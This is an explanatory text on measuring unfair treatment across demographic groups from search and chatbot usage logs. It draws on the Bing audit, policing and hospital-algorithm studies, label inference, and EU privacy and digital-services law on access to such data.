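A usage log contains whatever requests people happened to make, so the analyst has to decide which records to compare to make the comparison fair, and what counts as a good result. Mehrotra and colleagues had access to Bing's internal records and described each of these decisions, which makes their audit a good example to follow from start to finish. Search is also simpler to analyze than chat, because queries are short and clicks are easy to count.

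### From raw records to a raw gap

The team randomly sampled Bing's desktop and laptop users in the English-speaking US market over two weeks in February 2016. They removed automated traffic with standard bot filters, because a bot may click on everything or nothing, which would distort the results for its account's group. They also dropped queries that users had not typed by hand.

The group labels came from the age and gender that users gave when they registered. To catch false entries, the researchers predicted each user's age and gender from their search history and discarded anyone whose prediction did not match. This check would also remove a woman who searches the way most men do, so the remaining groups probably differed from each other more than the real groups do. The check left 4 million users in four age groups: under 18 (less than 1% of users), 18 to 34 (13%), 35 to 54 (41%)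 and 55 to 74 (45%).

To classify the queries by topic, the team sorted the top three results and any results that users clicked into the categories of a large web directory, and took the most common category. Nobody had asked the users whether they were satisfied, so the researchers chose four measures of behaviour as outcomes:

| Measure | What it records | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Graded utility | A model's four-level estimate of satisfaction, based on the search's outcome and the user's effort | Higher |
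| Reformulation rate | How often the user followed a query with a reworded one | Lower |
| Page click count | All clicks on the results page | Higher |
| Successful click count | Clicks after which the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds | Higher |

They averaged each measure within each query and then across queries, so that a few very popular searches would not dominate. A query made by ten people therefore counted as much as one made by a million, and the results describe the average query rather than the average user.

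Older users did better than younger ones on all four measures. On successful clicks, for example, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the youngest group scored 0 and the oldest 0.31. The rescaled scores show the direction of the gap but not its size in clicks. Men and women had nearly equal averages, although the team would have expected men to do slightly worse, because navigational searches, which are easier, made up 26% of men's queries and 28% of women's.

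### Matching near-identical searches

Matching compares only records that are alike in everything except the group. Mehrotra and colleagues kept navigational queries, because a person who types the name of a website usually wants that website. They then kept only queries with at least ten searches from every group. To hold the user's intent constant, they found the result on which users most often ended their search successfully for each query, and discarded every search that had not ended there. Finally, they required the first eight results to be the same.

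These filters left 1.2 million of the 32 million searches and 19,000 of the 16 million distinct queries. In this subset, most of the age gap disappeared, and the researchers found no gender gap. They concluded that the raw age gap was unlikely to reflect a real difference in satisfaction.

That conclusion covers fewer than 4% of the searches, and those were unusually easy. The matched searches scored much better than the full data because search engines usually handle a query well when every group makes it often. The first filter would almost certainly have removed searches about retirement planning, for example. In slides about the audit, Mehrotra and colleagues asked whether they had controlled for too much.

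### Modelling how hard a search is

A statistical model can use a much wider range of queries than matching can. The team fitted one to a random sample of 1.4 million searches:

expected outcome = f⁻¹(α + βX)

Here X is the difficulty of the query, α sets the level of the outcome, β is the effect of difficulty, and f⁻¹ converts the result to a suitable scale, such as a rate between 0 and 1. Each combination of age, gender and topic has its own α and β. With so many combinations, some contain few searches, and a handful of unusual searches could produce a large apparent gap. A multilevel model reduces this risk. It builds each α and β from an overall average, separate effects of age, gender and topic, and an effect of the particular combination. The model treats these effects as varying around zero, which pulls poorly measured ones towards zero.

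Signs of a difficult query, such as rewording, may vary with age. So the researchers ranked queries by graded utility separately within each group, then averaged each query's percentile positions across groups. If a query were harder than 80% of queries for younger users and 60% for older users, its difficulty would be 70%. Lower scores for one group on every query would not change these rankings.

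With difficulty and topic held constant, gender had little effect on any measure, but age affected all four. Older users did slightly better, and the difference in successful clicks was larger for harder queries. Matching had nearly removed this age gap. It may have reappeared because the model includes the harder searches that matching excluded, or because the model doesn't control for intent.

### Comparing searches in pairs

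Both methods estimate each group's satisfaction and then compare the estimates. The team also tried to measure the difference directly. They sampled about 62,000 queries and formed 2.7 billion random pairs in which people from different groups had made the same query. They then used rules to decide which person in each pair had been more satisfied. If only one had reworded the query, the other counted as more satisfied. Otherwise, they looked for a large difference in graded utility or in successful clicks, or a moderate difference in both. The remaining pairs counted as ties.

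To set the thresholds, the researchers multiplied upper estimates of the group differences in the multilevel model by 2.5, so that ordinary differences in habit would rarely determine how a pair was judged. But the rule about rewording had no such margin, so a group that tends to reword its queries would still look less satisfied.

Among pairs that were not ties, a user aged 55 to 74 had an estimated 0.56 probability of being more satisfied than a user under 18, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Gender again had little effect. All three methods agreed on this, which makes the result fairly convincing, at least for the kinds of behaviour the team measured.

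The researchers still doubted that the remaining age gap reflected a real difference in satisfaction. They applied the pairwise method to a competitor of Bing, using a week of searches from November 2011 that the analytics company comScore had collected from a consumer panel. Older users again seemed slightly more satisfied. The two companies had built their engines independently, so the researchers thought it more likely that their models had missed some other difference between the age groups than that both engines served older people better.

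This guess is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Two engines built by different companies can share a weakness, especially if both learn from what users click. The comScore data also allowed only one measure, the number of clicks on the results page, which can rise because the results are interesting or because the first few were useless.

### When a measure means different things in different groups

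Successful clicks and graded utility both depend on how long people stay on a page, so slower reading could account for part of the older users' advantage. Mehrotra and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether older people read more slowly. Laboratory experiments had not found substantial age differences in ordinary reading time, but other research had found them when relevant and irrelevant text were mixed, as on many web pages.

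An analyst could ask a sample of users from each group whether a result had helped, and check whether the same behaviour goes with the same answer in every group. But the answers may not be comparable across groups either. In *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment with chatbots, more frequent chatbot users reported higher satisfaction but were less likely to complete their task. If the men in a usage log used chatbots more often than the women, they could give higher ratings even though the chatbot had helped them less.

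### Controls that hide unfairness

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the mistake of controlling for something that is itself part of the unfair treatment. Analysts usually worry about the opposite mistake, leaving out a relevant difference between groups. The paper uses an example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, based on *Griggs*, in which Duke Power required a high-school diploma that had little to do with the work. If an analyst compares only Black and White workers who have the same education, the racial gap will shrink, because the diploma rule helped produce it. Similarly, an analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would have found no discrimination by lenders who refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

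Matching in the Bing audit carried this risk. The filters kept only successful searches, so if younger users had given up more often, their failures would have been removed. If Bing had shown one group worse results, the requirement for identical results pages would have removed those searches too. The matched data therefore seem better suited to testing the measures than to testing Bing. They show that when people of different ages made the same easy search and got the same results page and the same successful result, the measures were similar.

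The multilevel model has a milder form of the problem. Its difficulty score is based on how well searches went on Bing, so a query that Bing handled badly for everyone counts as difficult even if a better search engine would handle it well. Controlling for difficulty then removes any gap that arises because one group makes more of those queries, even if Bing has neglected the subjects the group cares about.

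Jung and colleagues propose a way to control for relevant differences without removing too much of the gap being measured. The analyst uses all the available information to estimate the one thing that should justify the decision, then controls only for that estimate. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011, treating the chance of finding a weapon as the justification for a search. Among people with a similar estimated chance, officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than White ones, and the gaps were much larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for everything in the records. Finally, the analyst calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the gap. The New York result appeared to hold even allowing for quite strong unrecorded factors.

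The method needs a clear objective, such as finding weapons, but a chatbot's answers have no single objective. An analyst of chat logs can still follow the principle by controlling for what the user asked and what information they supplied, and by not controlling for anything that happened after the chatbot replied.

### Why conversations are harder to compare

Chat logs rarely allow close matching, because two people seldom write the same paragraph. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) note in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* that it is difficult to separate bias from topic, sentence structure and context in real text, and they used artificial sentences for most of their audit. Analysts who use real conversations have to compare broader categories. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, groups users by demographics, psychological profile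 and what they talk about, and tests whether the chatbots' responses differ between these groups. But two people who raise the same subject may need different replies, as with searches about retirement.

A user's replies also help shape how a conversation develops. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll who talk to the same chatbot, which has instructions to be rude. Both conversations open with the same message, but the therapist calms the exchange while the troll makes it worse. Even the same sentence from the chatbot can seem sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a hostile one. An analyst could try to compare only conversations with the same history, but after a few messages each history may be unique.

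Logs of human counselling have the same problem. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied a text-based crisis service. If conversations there go better when counsellors use positive language, the language may have contributed little, because a friendly client may both draw it out and be easier to help. When the researchers allowed for differences in circumstances, the apparent effects of counsellors' behaviour often shrank. Likewise, a chatbot may be warmer towards one group because members of that group write warmer messages.

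Later messages depend on earlier answers, so an analyst can easily control for too much and hide a real gap between groups. Suppose men and women ask a chatbot the same questions, and its first answer is correct for 80% of the men and 60% of the women. Everyone who gets a wrong answer writes back, and everyone else leaves. If the analyst compares only conversations of the same length, the gap disappears, because every one-answer conversation began with a correct answer and every longer one began with a wrong answer, for men and women alike.

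Comparing only first answers avoids this problem, since the user wrote the first request before getting any reply. But it misses harm that builds up over several messages, and earlier conversations may already have changed how the user asks.

Operators can also randomly assign users to one of two versions of a chatbot and check whether the gap between groups is smaller with one of them. Fresh and Shin explain that random assignment identifies the effect of using one system rather than another, but not which part of the conversation made the difference. The comparison becomes unreliable if either version changes during the test or adapts to what earlier users wrote. It also can't explain the gap that remains in the better version.

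### Using later outcomes

Some records can be linked to what happened to people afterwards, which gives the analyst an outcome that doesn't depend on clicks or ratings. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to study a commercial program that was not a language model. A large hospital used the program's risk scores to choose patients for extra care. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to later diagnoses, laboratory tests and costs.

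They then compared patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

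Comparing people with the same score matters because averages can mislead. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If the White applicants it accepts have a 95% chance and the Black applicants a 99% chance, Black borrowers will repay more often. The bank will seem to have held Black applicants to a higher standard, although it applied the same rule to everyone.

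The health program was biased because it predicted future medical costs, which its developers had used as a stand-in for medical need. At the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, for reasons that may include poorer access to care and differences in how doctors treated them. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an analyst who had chosen cost as the outcome would have found almost no bias in the same records.

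Changing the patient's name could not have revealed the problem, because the program calculated scores from insurance claims and did not use race. The same claims would have produced the same score under any name. In a comment that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that ethnicity is complex and few aspects of it are as easy to test as a name, so experiments can underestimate discrimination. To find this bias, an auditor needed to know which patients were equally ill, and their later health records contained that information.

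Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new versions of the program, which differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each version rated as highest risk.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
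| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected group still accounted for a large part of total costs. The program's maker repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The maker then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

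Changing the program's inputs would have been a less reliable fix. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes later guidance by Obermeyer's team that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". The choice of inputs can still affect the size of the bias. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalysed an artificial copy of the hospital data and found that when only a stand-in such as cost is available, leaving out some inputs can make a program fairer and more accurate.

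Later outcomes can also be biased. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares doctors' diagnoses of diabetes with a measure that also counts cases found by blood tests. A model trained on the diagnoses underestimated risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, a count of diagnosed conditions will understate how ill those patients are, and the real gap at the hospital may have been larger than 4.8 to 3.8. The laboratory results are a useful check because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered.

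Few chatbot logs have outcome data as good as this. An operator may be able to record whether a program the chatbot wrote ran correctly, or whether the user came back with the same question the next day. For medical or legal advice, the operator would usually need records outside the log to learn what the user did and whether the advice helped.

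## Whose conversations are in the logs, and how their group is known

Even a well-matched comparison covers only the people in the log. The Bing audit, for example, missed anyone who had already given up on Bing. Statisticians call this problem selection, which distorts results when the people or conversations recorded are not a random sample of those the analyst wants to study. It can arise when people decide whether to try a chatbot, whether to keep using it, what to ask, and whether to let anyone record their conversations. The analyst also needs to know each person's group, which few chatbot logs record.

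### Who joins, who stays and what they ask

A chatbot's first users can differ a lot from its later ones. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that roughly 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2023 had traditionally male names. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, feminine names made up 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52% by July 2025. A log from 2023 would contain relatively few women, and these early adopters may have used ChatGPT differently from women who joined later.

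Use also varies with social class. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 English speakers for *The AI Gap*, most of them in the United States or Britain, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder. People on the bottom three steps tended to use chatbots less often than people on the top three. They tended to use them for brainstorming, general-knowledge questions and casual conversation, while people higher up did more writing, coding and data analysis. The researchers also collected 6,482 prompts. Prompts from the lower group averaged 27 words, against 18 for the upper group, and more often included "hello" and "thank you".

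A random sample of conversations would thus contain too few from poorer people, and those few would differ from the rest in subject and style. The researchers recruited 380 extra people from the two ends of the class scale, so the survey can't show what share of chatbot users belongs to each class. Participants also supplied their own prompts and could leave out anything they didn't want to share.

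Bassignana and colleagues cite a standard theory that people who have had bad experiences with a technology are less likely to adopt it. If that holds for chatbots, a log can look fair because the people the chatbot served badly have stopped using it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women try a chatbot in January, and all ask the same number of questions. The chatbot poorly handles the way some people write, giving them good answers 40% of the time and everyone else good answers 90% of the time.

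| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People served well | 800 | 500 |
| People served badly | 200 | 500 |
| Good answers in January | 80% | 65% |
| Good answers in June, after everyone served badly has left | 90% | 90% |

The gap is 15 points in January and zero in June, although the chatbot hasn't changed. If one in ten of the badly served people stayed, the June gap would be about 3 points. One sign of the problem remains in the June log, where women make up 38% of users, down from half. An analyst can avoid the mistake by comparing the first conversations of everyone who joined in the same month, and by reporting how many people in each group came back. A difference in return rates doesn't prove bad service, since people also leave when they have finished what they came to do.

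*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about which users stay. It followed 11,905 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. People who went on to use the chatbot on many days had completed more of their tasks from the start. That pattern would be expected if badly served people leave, but the study did not test whether poor answers drove anyone away. Its measure of completion is also weak. Two human judges agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. In a check on a second dataset, many conversations that the labelling model had marked incomplete had no concrete task, such as when the user typed only "Hi".

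The same study found that individual users changed their habits very little. Copilot's overall trends came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. If the gap between men and women narrows over a year, an operator should check whether its users have changed before attributing the improvement to its own work, because the women in the second log may be different people with different requests.

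### How police records can hide discrimination

Research on policing gives the clearest account of this problem. Police records include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, comparing what happened to people after they were stopped can understate discrimination or even reverse its apparent direction.

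Suppose officers see 100 Black people and 100 White people who behave in the same ways. In each group, ten are committing a serious crime and 90 are doing something minor. Officers stop all the Black people but only the ten White people committing serious crimes. They use force in half of the serious stops and a tenth of the minor ones, whatever the person's race. In total, they use force on 14 Black people and five White people. But the records will show force in only 14% of stops of Black people (14 of 100) and in 50% of stops of White people (5 of 10), so an analyst might conclude that officers are harsher on White people. Comparing only the serious cases would suggest equal treatment, but it would leave out the nine Black people who faced force after being stopped for minor behavior, for which officers stopped no White people.

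Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let m be the rate of force in recorded stops of Black people and w the rate in stops of White people. Let ρ be the share of the stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been White. Had all the stopped Black people been White, a share ρ would have faced no force, because officers would have let them pass, and the rest would have faced it at the rate w. The effect of race on the people in the record is then

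m − (1 − ρ)w = (m − w) + ρw

In the example, m − w is −36 points and ρw is 0.9 × 50 = 45 points, so the effect is 9 points, which matches the nine people. But police records contain almost no information about ρ.

For about 5 million stops in New York from 2003 to 2013, Knox and colleagues took ρ from earlier research, which implied that 32% of stops of Black people were discriminatory. An analysis that ignores selection attributes 10% of the force used against Black and Hispanic people to discrimination, and the corrected figure is 39%. (A 2026 *Corrigendum* reports a coding error that slightly changes a separate table of estimates for Black people but no substantive conclusion.) The correction assumes that officers never stop a White person whom they would have let pass if Black, and that encounters are comparable once the analyst accounts for the recorded circumstances. The direction of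 the correction is more convincing than the exact 39%. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) uses a different measure that needs weaker assumptions, and also finds that ignoring selection may severely understate the disparity.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that selection is less of a problem when the question concerns only a later decision. Their example is a prosecutor who reads arrest reports and decides whom to charge. Even if the arrests were discriminatory, an analyst can estimate whether the prosecutor would have charged the same people had the reports given a different race. The analyst must account for everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. If witness statements were missing from the analyst's files, for example, the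 estimate could be biased if such statements were more common for one race.

Both arguments apply to chatbots. A complete log contains the text the model received, so an analyst studying how the model answers recorded messages has less reason to worry about missing information than in the prosecutor's case. But that analysis leaves out the questions people didn't ask because they had given up on the chatbot. Knox and colleagues note that researchers could measure the full effect of race on policing if they also knew how many people of each race officers had encountered, which traffic cameras could help count. The equivalent for a chatbot is the number of people in each group who ever tried it.

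### Public logs and donated conversations

Outside researchers rarely get an operator's full log, so they mostly use conversations that people have agreed to share. *WildChat* (2024) describes one of the largest public collections. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, if they agreed to have their data collected and shared. The released records include browser details and a scrambled version of each internet address, but not the user's age, sex or race.

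The offer attracted unusual use. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that people may have chosen the service for sensitive or forbidden requests. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations involved writing fiction, much of it for a small number of heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot, and the subjects differed even among people active on ten days or fewer:

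| Subject | Share of Copilot conversations | Share of WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active users. If occasional users get worse answers, WildChat will contain too few of the people a fairness study most needs. It is also a poor source for studying which users leave. Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each scrambled address as a person, so someone who changed networks was counted more than once, and people who shared a network were counted as one. They also dropped records from September 2024 onwards, because many later prompts followed identical templates and looked like automated use. A similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has conversations from up to 210,000 addresses, but *Priming,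 Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that its information about users is also limited.

Researchers can instead ask people to donate their own records. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. The donors reported their own age and gender. Most of the conversations took place before the study began, so the donors were not writing them for researchers.

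The study recruited these donors from a site that pays people for small online tasks. Men made up 77% of the donors in India and 45% in Brazil. The study accepted only active ChatGPT users, so it excluded anyone who had given up on the tool, just as the June log did in the invented example. It also did not measure whether the answers were good.

The donated collection is smaller for comparing groups than its number of conversations suggests. Only 50 of the donors were women in Pakistan, for example. Half the donors gave 60 conversations or fewer, but the average was 162, so heavy users count for much more than others in any average over conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella allowed for this by resampling whole people instead of separate conversations. Of the 21 differences between demographic groups that seemed clear at first, only four remained after a correction for multiple comparisons.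 *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also collected donated conversations, which were longer than WildChat's, but its sample of 300 people has even less power to compare groups.

### Guessing a user's group

People's own statements are usually the best source of group labels. Bassignana and colleagues compared participants' answers with their profiles on the recruitment site, and fewer than 2.5% conflicted on gender, ethnicity or age. But operators often don't ask, and the law sometimes limits what they may ask. Analysts then infer the group from a name, a location or the text itself. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that inferring gender from names misclassifies people whose names don't clearly indicate it, a particular concern for Indian names.

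Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose men get good answers 80% of the time and women 75%. If the analyst mislabels 15% of each group, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the quality of the answers, then the people labelled men are 85% men and 15% women. Their average is 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 75 = 79.25%. The average for people labelled women is 75.75%, so the true 5-point gap appears as 3.5. In general,

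apparent gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

where a and b are the shares of the two labelled groups who really belong to the other group. Here both are 0.15. An analyst who knows the two shares can divide by 0.7 and recover the 5 points.

The distortion is worse for a small minority. If the second group makes up 10% of users and the analyst still mislabels 15% of each group, about 61% of the people labelled as minority members actually belong to the majority. The 5-point gap then appears as 1.8 points.

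Mistakes about users' groups that are related to the outcome can instead make a gap look larger. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers 80% of the time when a name looks male and 75% when it looks female. If 15% of men and 15% of women have misleading names, men get good answers 79.25% of the time and women 75.75%, a gap of 3.5 points. But an analyst who reads names the same way as the chatbot will find a gap of 5 points. That figure correctly measures the chatbot's response to names but overstates the difference between men and women.

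Labels based on what people write carry a similar risk. Men using the first of the two invented chatbots described earlier asked mostly about coding, women asked mostly about health, and the true gap was 18 points. An analyst who labelled everyone asking about code a man and everyone asking about health a woman would find a gap of 30 points. Text can also be a poor predictor of a person's group. Bassignana and colleagues trained a simple program to tell the three social classes apart by their prompts, and it scored 39 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest class.

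### When labelling errors follow the outcome

American regulators have faced this problem in lending, because companies that issue credit cards or car loans are generally not allowed to require applicants to state their race. The federal consumer finance regulator has used a formula that estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. The formula supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics then found that such estimates tended to exaggerate disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

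They imagine two neighbourhoods. Of 100 loan applicants in the first, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, and the second has the reverse. The analyst knows each neighbourhood's make-up but not any applicant's group. The first two lending policies in the table are theirs, and the third shows that the error can also go the other way. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means group A's members get loans more often than group B's.

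| Approval rates for A and B in the first neighbourhood | Approval rates for A and B in the second | True gap | Gap if everyone gets the local majority's label | Gap with fractional labels | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 | exactly 40 |
| 70% and 80% | 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| 70% and 50% | 90% and 70% | 12 | −12 | −5 | −60 to 48 |

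Under the first policy, the majority label counts B's successful applicants as members of A and A's rejected applicants as members of B, so the measured gap is 100 points when the true gap is 40. Under the third policy, the lender disadvantages B within each neighbourhood but approves more loans in neighbourhoods where B is the majority, so the labels make B appear to be favoured.

Chen and colleagues propose fractional labels, which count each applicant in the first neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This method gives the right answer when neighbours from different groups are equally likely to get a loan, as under the first policy. It understates the gap if B's members are less likely to get a loan than their neighbours from A, and overstates it if they are more likely to.

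The researchers tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants stated their race. They predicted race from the make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood. Assigning a label only when the probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and stricter thresholds tended to make the error worse. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. Fractional labels understated the gaps. The true gaps lay between the two estimates in these data, but analysts can't rely on that, because the two estimates err in the same direction under the second and third policies in the table.

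*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses a different approach, quantification, to estimate the size of each group among people with a given outcome without trying to label each person correctly. An analyst can also report a range, as in the last column of the table. Under the second policy, 73 of the 100 applicants in the first neighbourhood get loans. At least 43 of those loans went to A, even if all 30 members of B got one, and at most 70 did, because A has only 70 members there. By the same reasoning, A received between 0 and 27 loans in the second neighbourhood, and together these limits put the overall gap between −14 and 94 points. Knox and colleagues use inequalities of this kind to bound the effect of race in police records. The range needs no assumption about how neighbours compare, but it is often too wide to show whether a gap exists.

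Better labels for even some users would reduce the uncertainty from inferring users' groups. An operator could ask a random sample of users to state their group, then compare how often the inferred labels are wrong for people who got good answers and for people who got poor ones. People who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse, so the operator should also compare both groups on everything the log records about them.

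## Privacy law and access to logs

An operator that asks its users for their race, or infers it from their surnames, creates some of the most tightly regulated data in European law. A chat log is sensitive even without such labels, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. As a result, few people can study a full log, and most of them work for the company that runs the chatbot.

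### Who can study the records

| Who | What they can see | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The consumer conversations it has kept, with account details | What users did afterwards, and usually their race or class |
| A business customer | Its own users' conversations, which it can link to its other files | How the same model treats other companies' users |
| A regulator or court | Records it has the legal power to demand | Records the company deleted, or that nobody knew to ask for |
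| A researcher with public or donated logs | The full text of those conversations | Whether the rest of the log looks similar |
| A reader of the developer's report | The figures the developer chose to publish | Whether another analysis would give a different answer |

A bank that runs a chatbot for its account holders can link each conversation to the customer's age, address and later complaints, but the model's developer can't. Developers' published research often leaves out such conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies conversations with Claude, but its published results exclude business customers and all software that other companies have built on the model.

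Readers have to take much of a developer's report on trust. Eloundou and colleagues state that their ChatGPT results are "not directly reproducible due to data privacy", although other developers could apply the same method to their own logs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports contain only summary statistics, which outsiders can't re-analyse. An outsider who suspected that a company had controlled for too much, as the Bing researchers feared they had, could not rerun the comparison without that control.

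### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. These are data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade-union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex, age and income are not on the list, so an operator can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs one of Article 9's exceptions to compare Black users with White users.

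Article 9 of the GDPR probably still applies when an analyst only guesses a person's race. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article covers data that reveal a trait indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. Estimating each user's race from a surname and address is the same kind of deduction, even if many of the estimates are wrong.

One exception is explicit consent, but the users who agree may differ from those who refuse. Another applies when a law authorises the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gave this authority for detecting bias, but only to providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants but not most general chatbots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. It extends the permission to providers of other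 AI systems and models, such as a chatbot's developer, and to deployers, the organisations that use them, such as a bank.

The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and it comes with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
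- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not let other parties receive or access the data.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them and why other data would not do.

The first condition affects the two methods of checking for unfair treatment differently. A name-swap audit uses invented names, which are synthetic data, so a company that only wants to measure a cue effect would struggle to justify collecting its users' race. A company that wants to measure an observed gap has a stronger case, because invented users can't show what real users received. It could cite the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs, since changing patients' names could not have revealed the problem.

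The ban on sharing means Article 4a helps companies examine themselves more than it helps anyone else check their work. An outside researcher who wanted the same race labels would need another legal basis, and the company might already have deleted them. The article also "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection" for the newly included providers and deployers. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for many systems to 2027 and 2028.

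In January 2026, while the amendment was still a proposal, Europe's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Their caution is reasonable, because a file that records users' race can cause harm if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose. But a company without such data can't find a racial gap that comes from what people ask or how they write. Article 4a seems a fair compromise for the company's own analysts, though it does little for independent verification. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

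### Whether researchers can demand chatbot logs

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service in this tier. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that the Commission and the Irish regulator can compel the company to provide data.

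*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the DSA. Article 40(12) lets them apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, such as posts on a social network. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so this offers little to someone studying usage logs. Under Article 40(4), a regulator vets the researcher and the project, then requests internal data from the company. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge the company's response to them. Article 34 lists negative effects on the right to non-discrimination among those risks, so a study of unfair treatment should qualify.

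It is less clear which conversations OpenAI would have to provide. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite the precedent of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission's own description allows a broad reading. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

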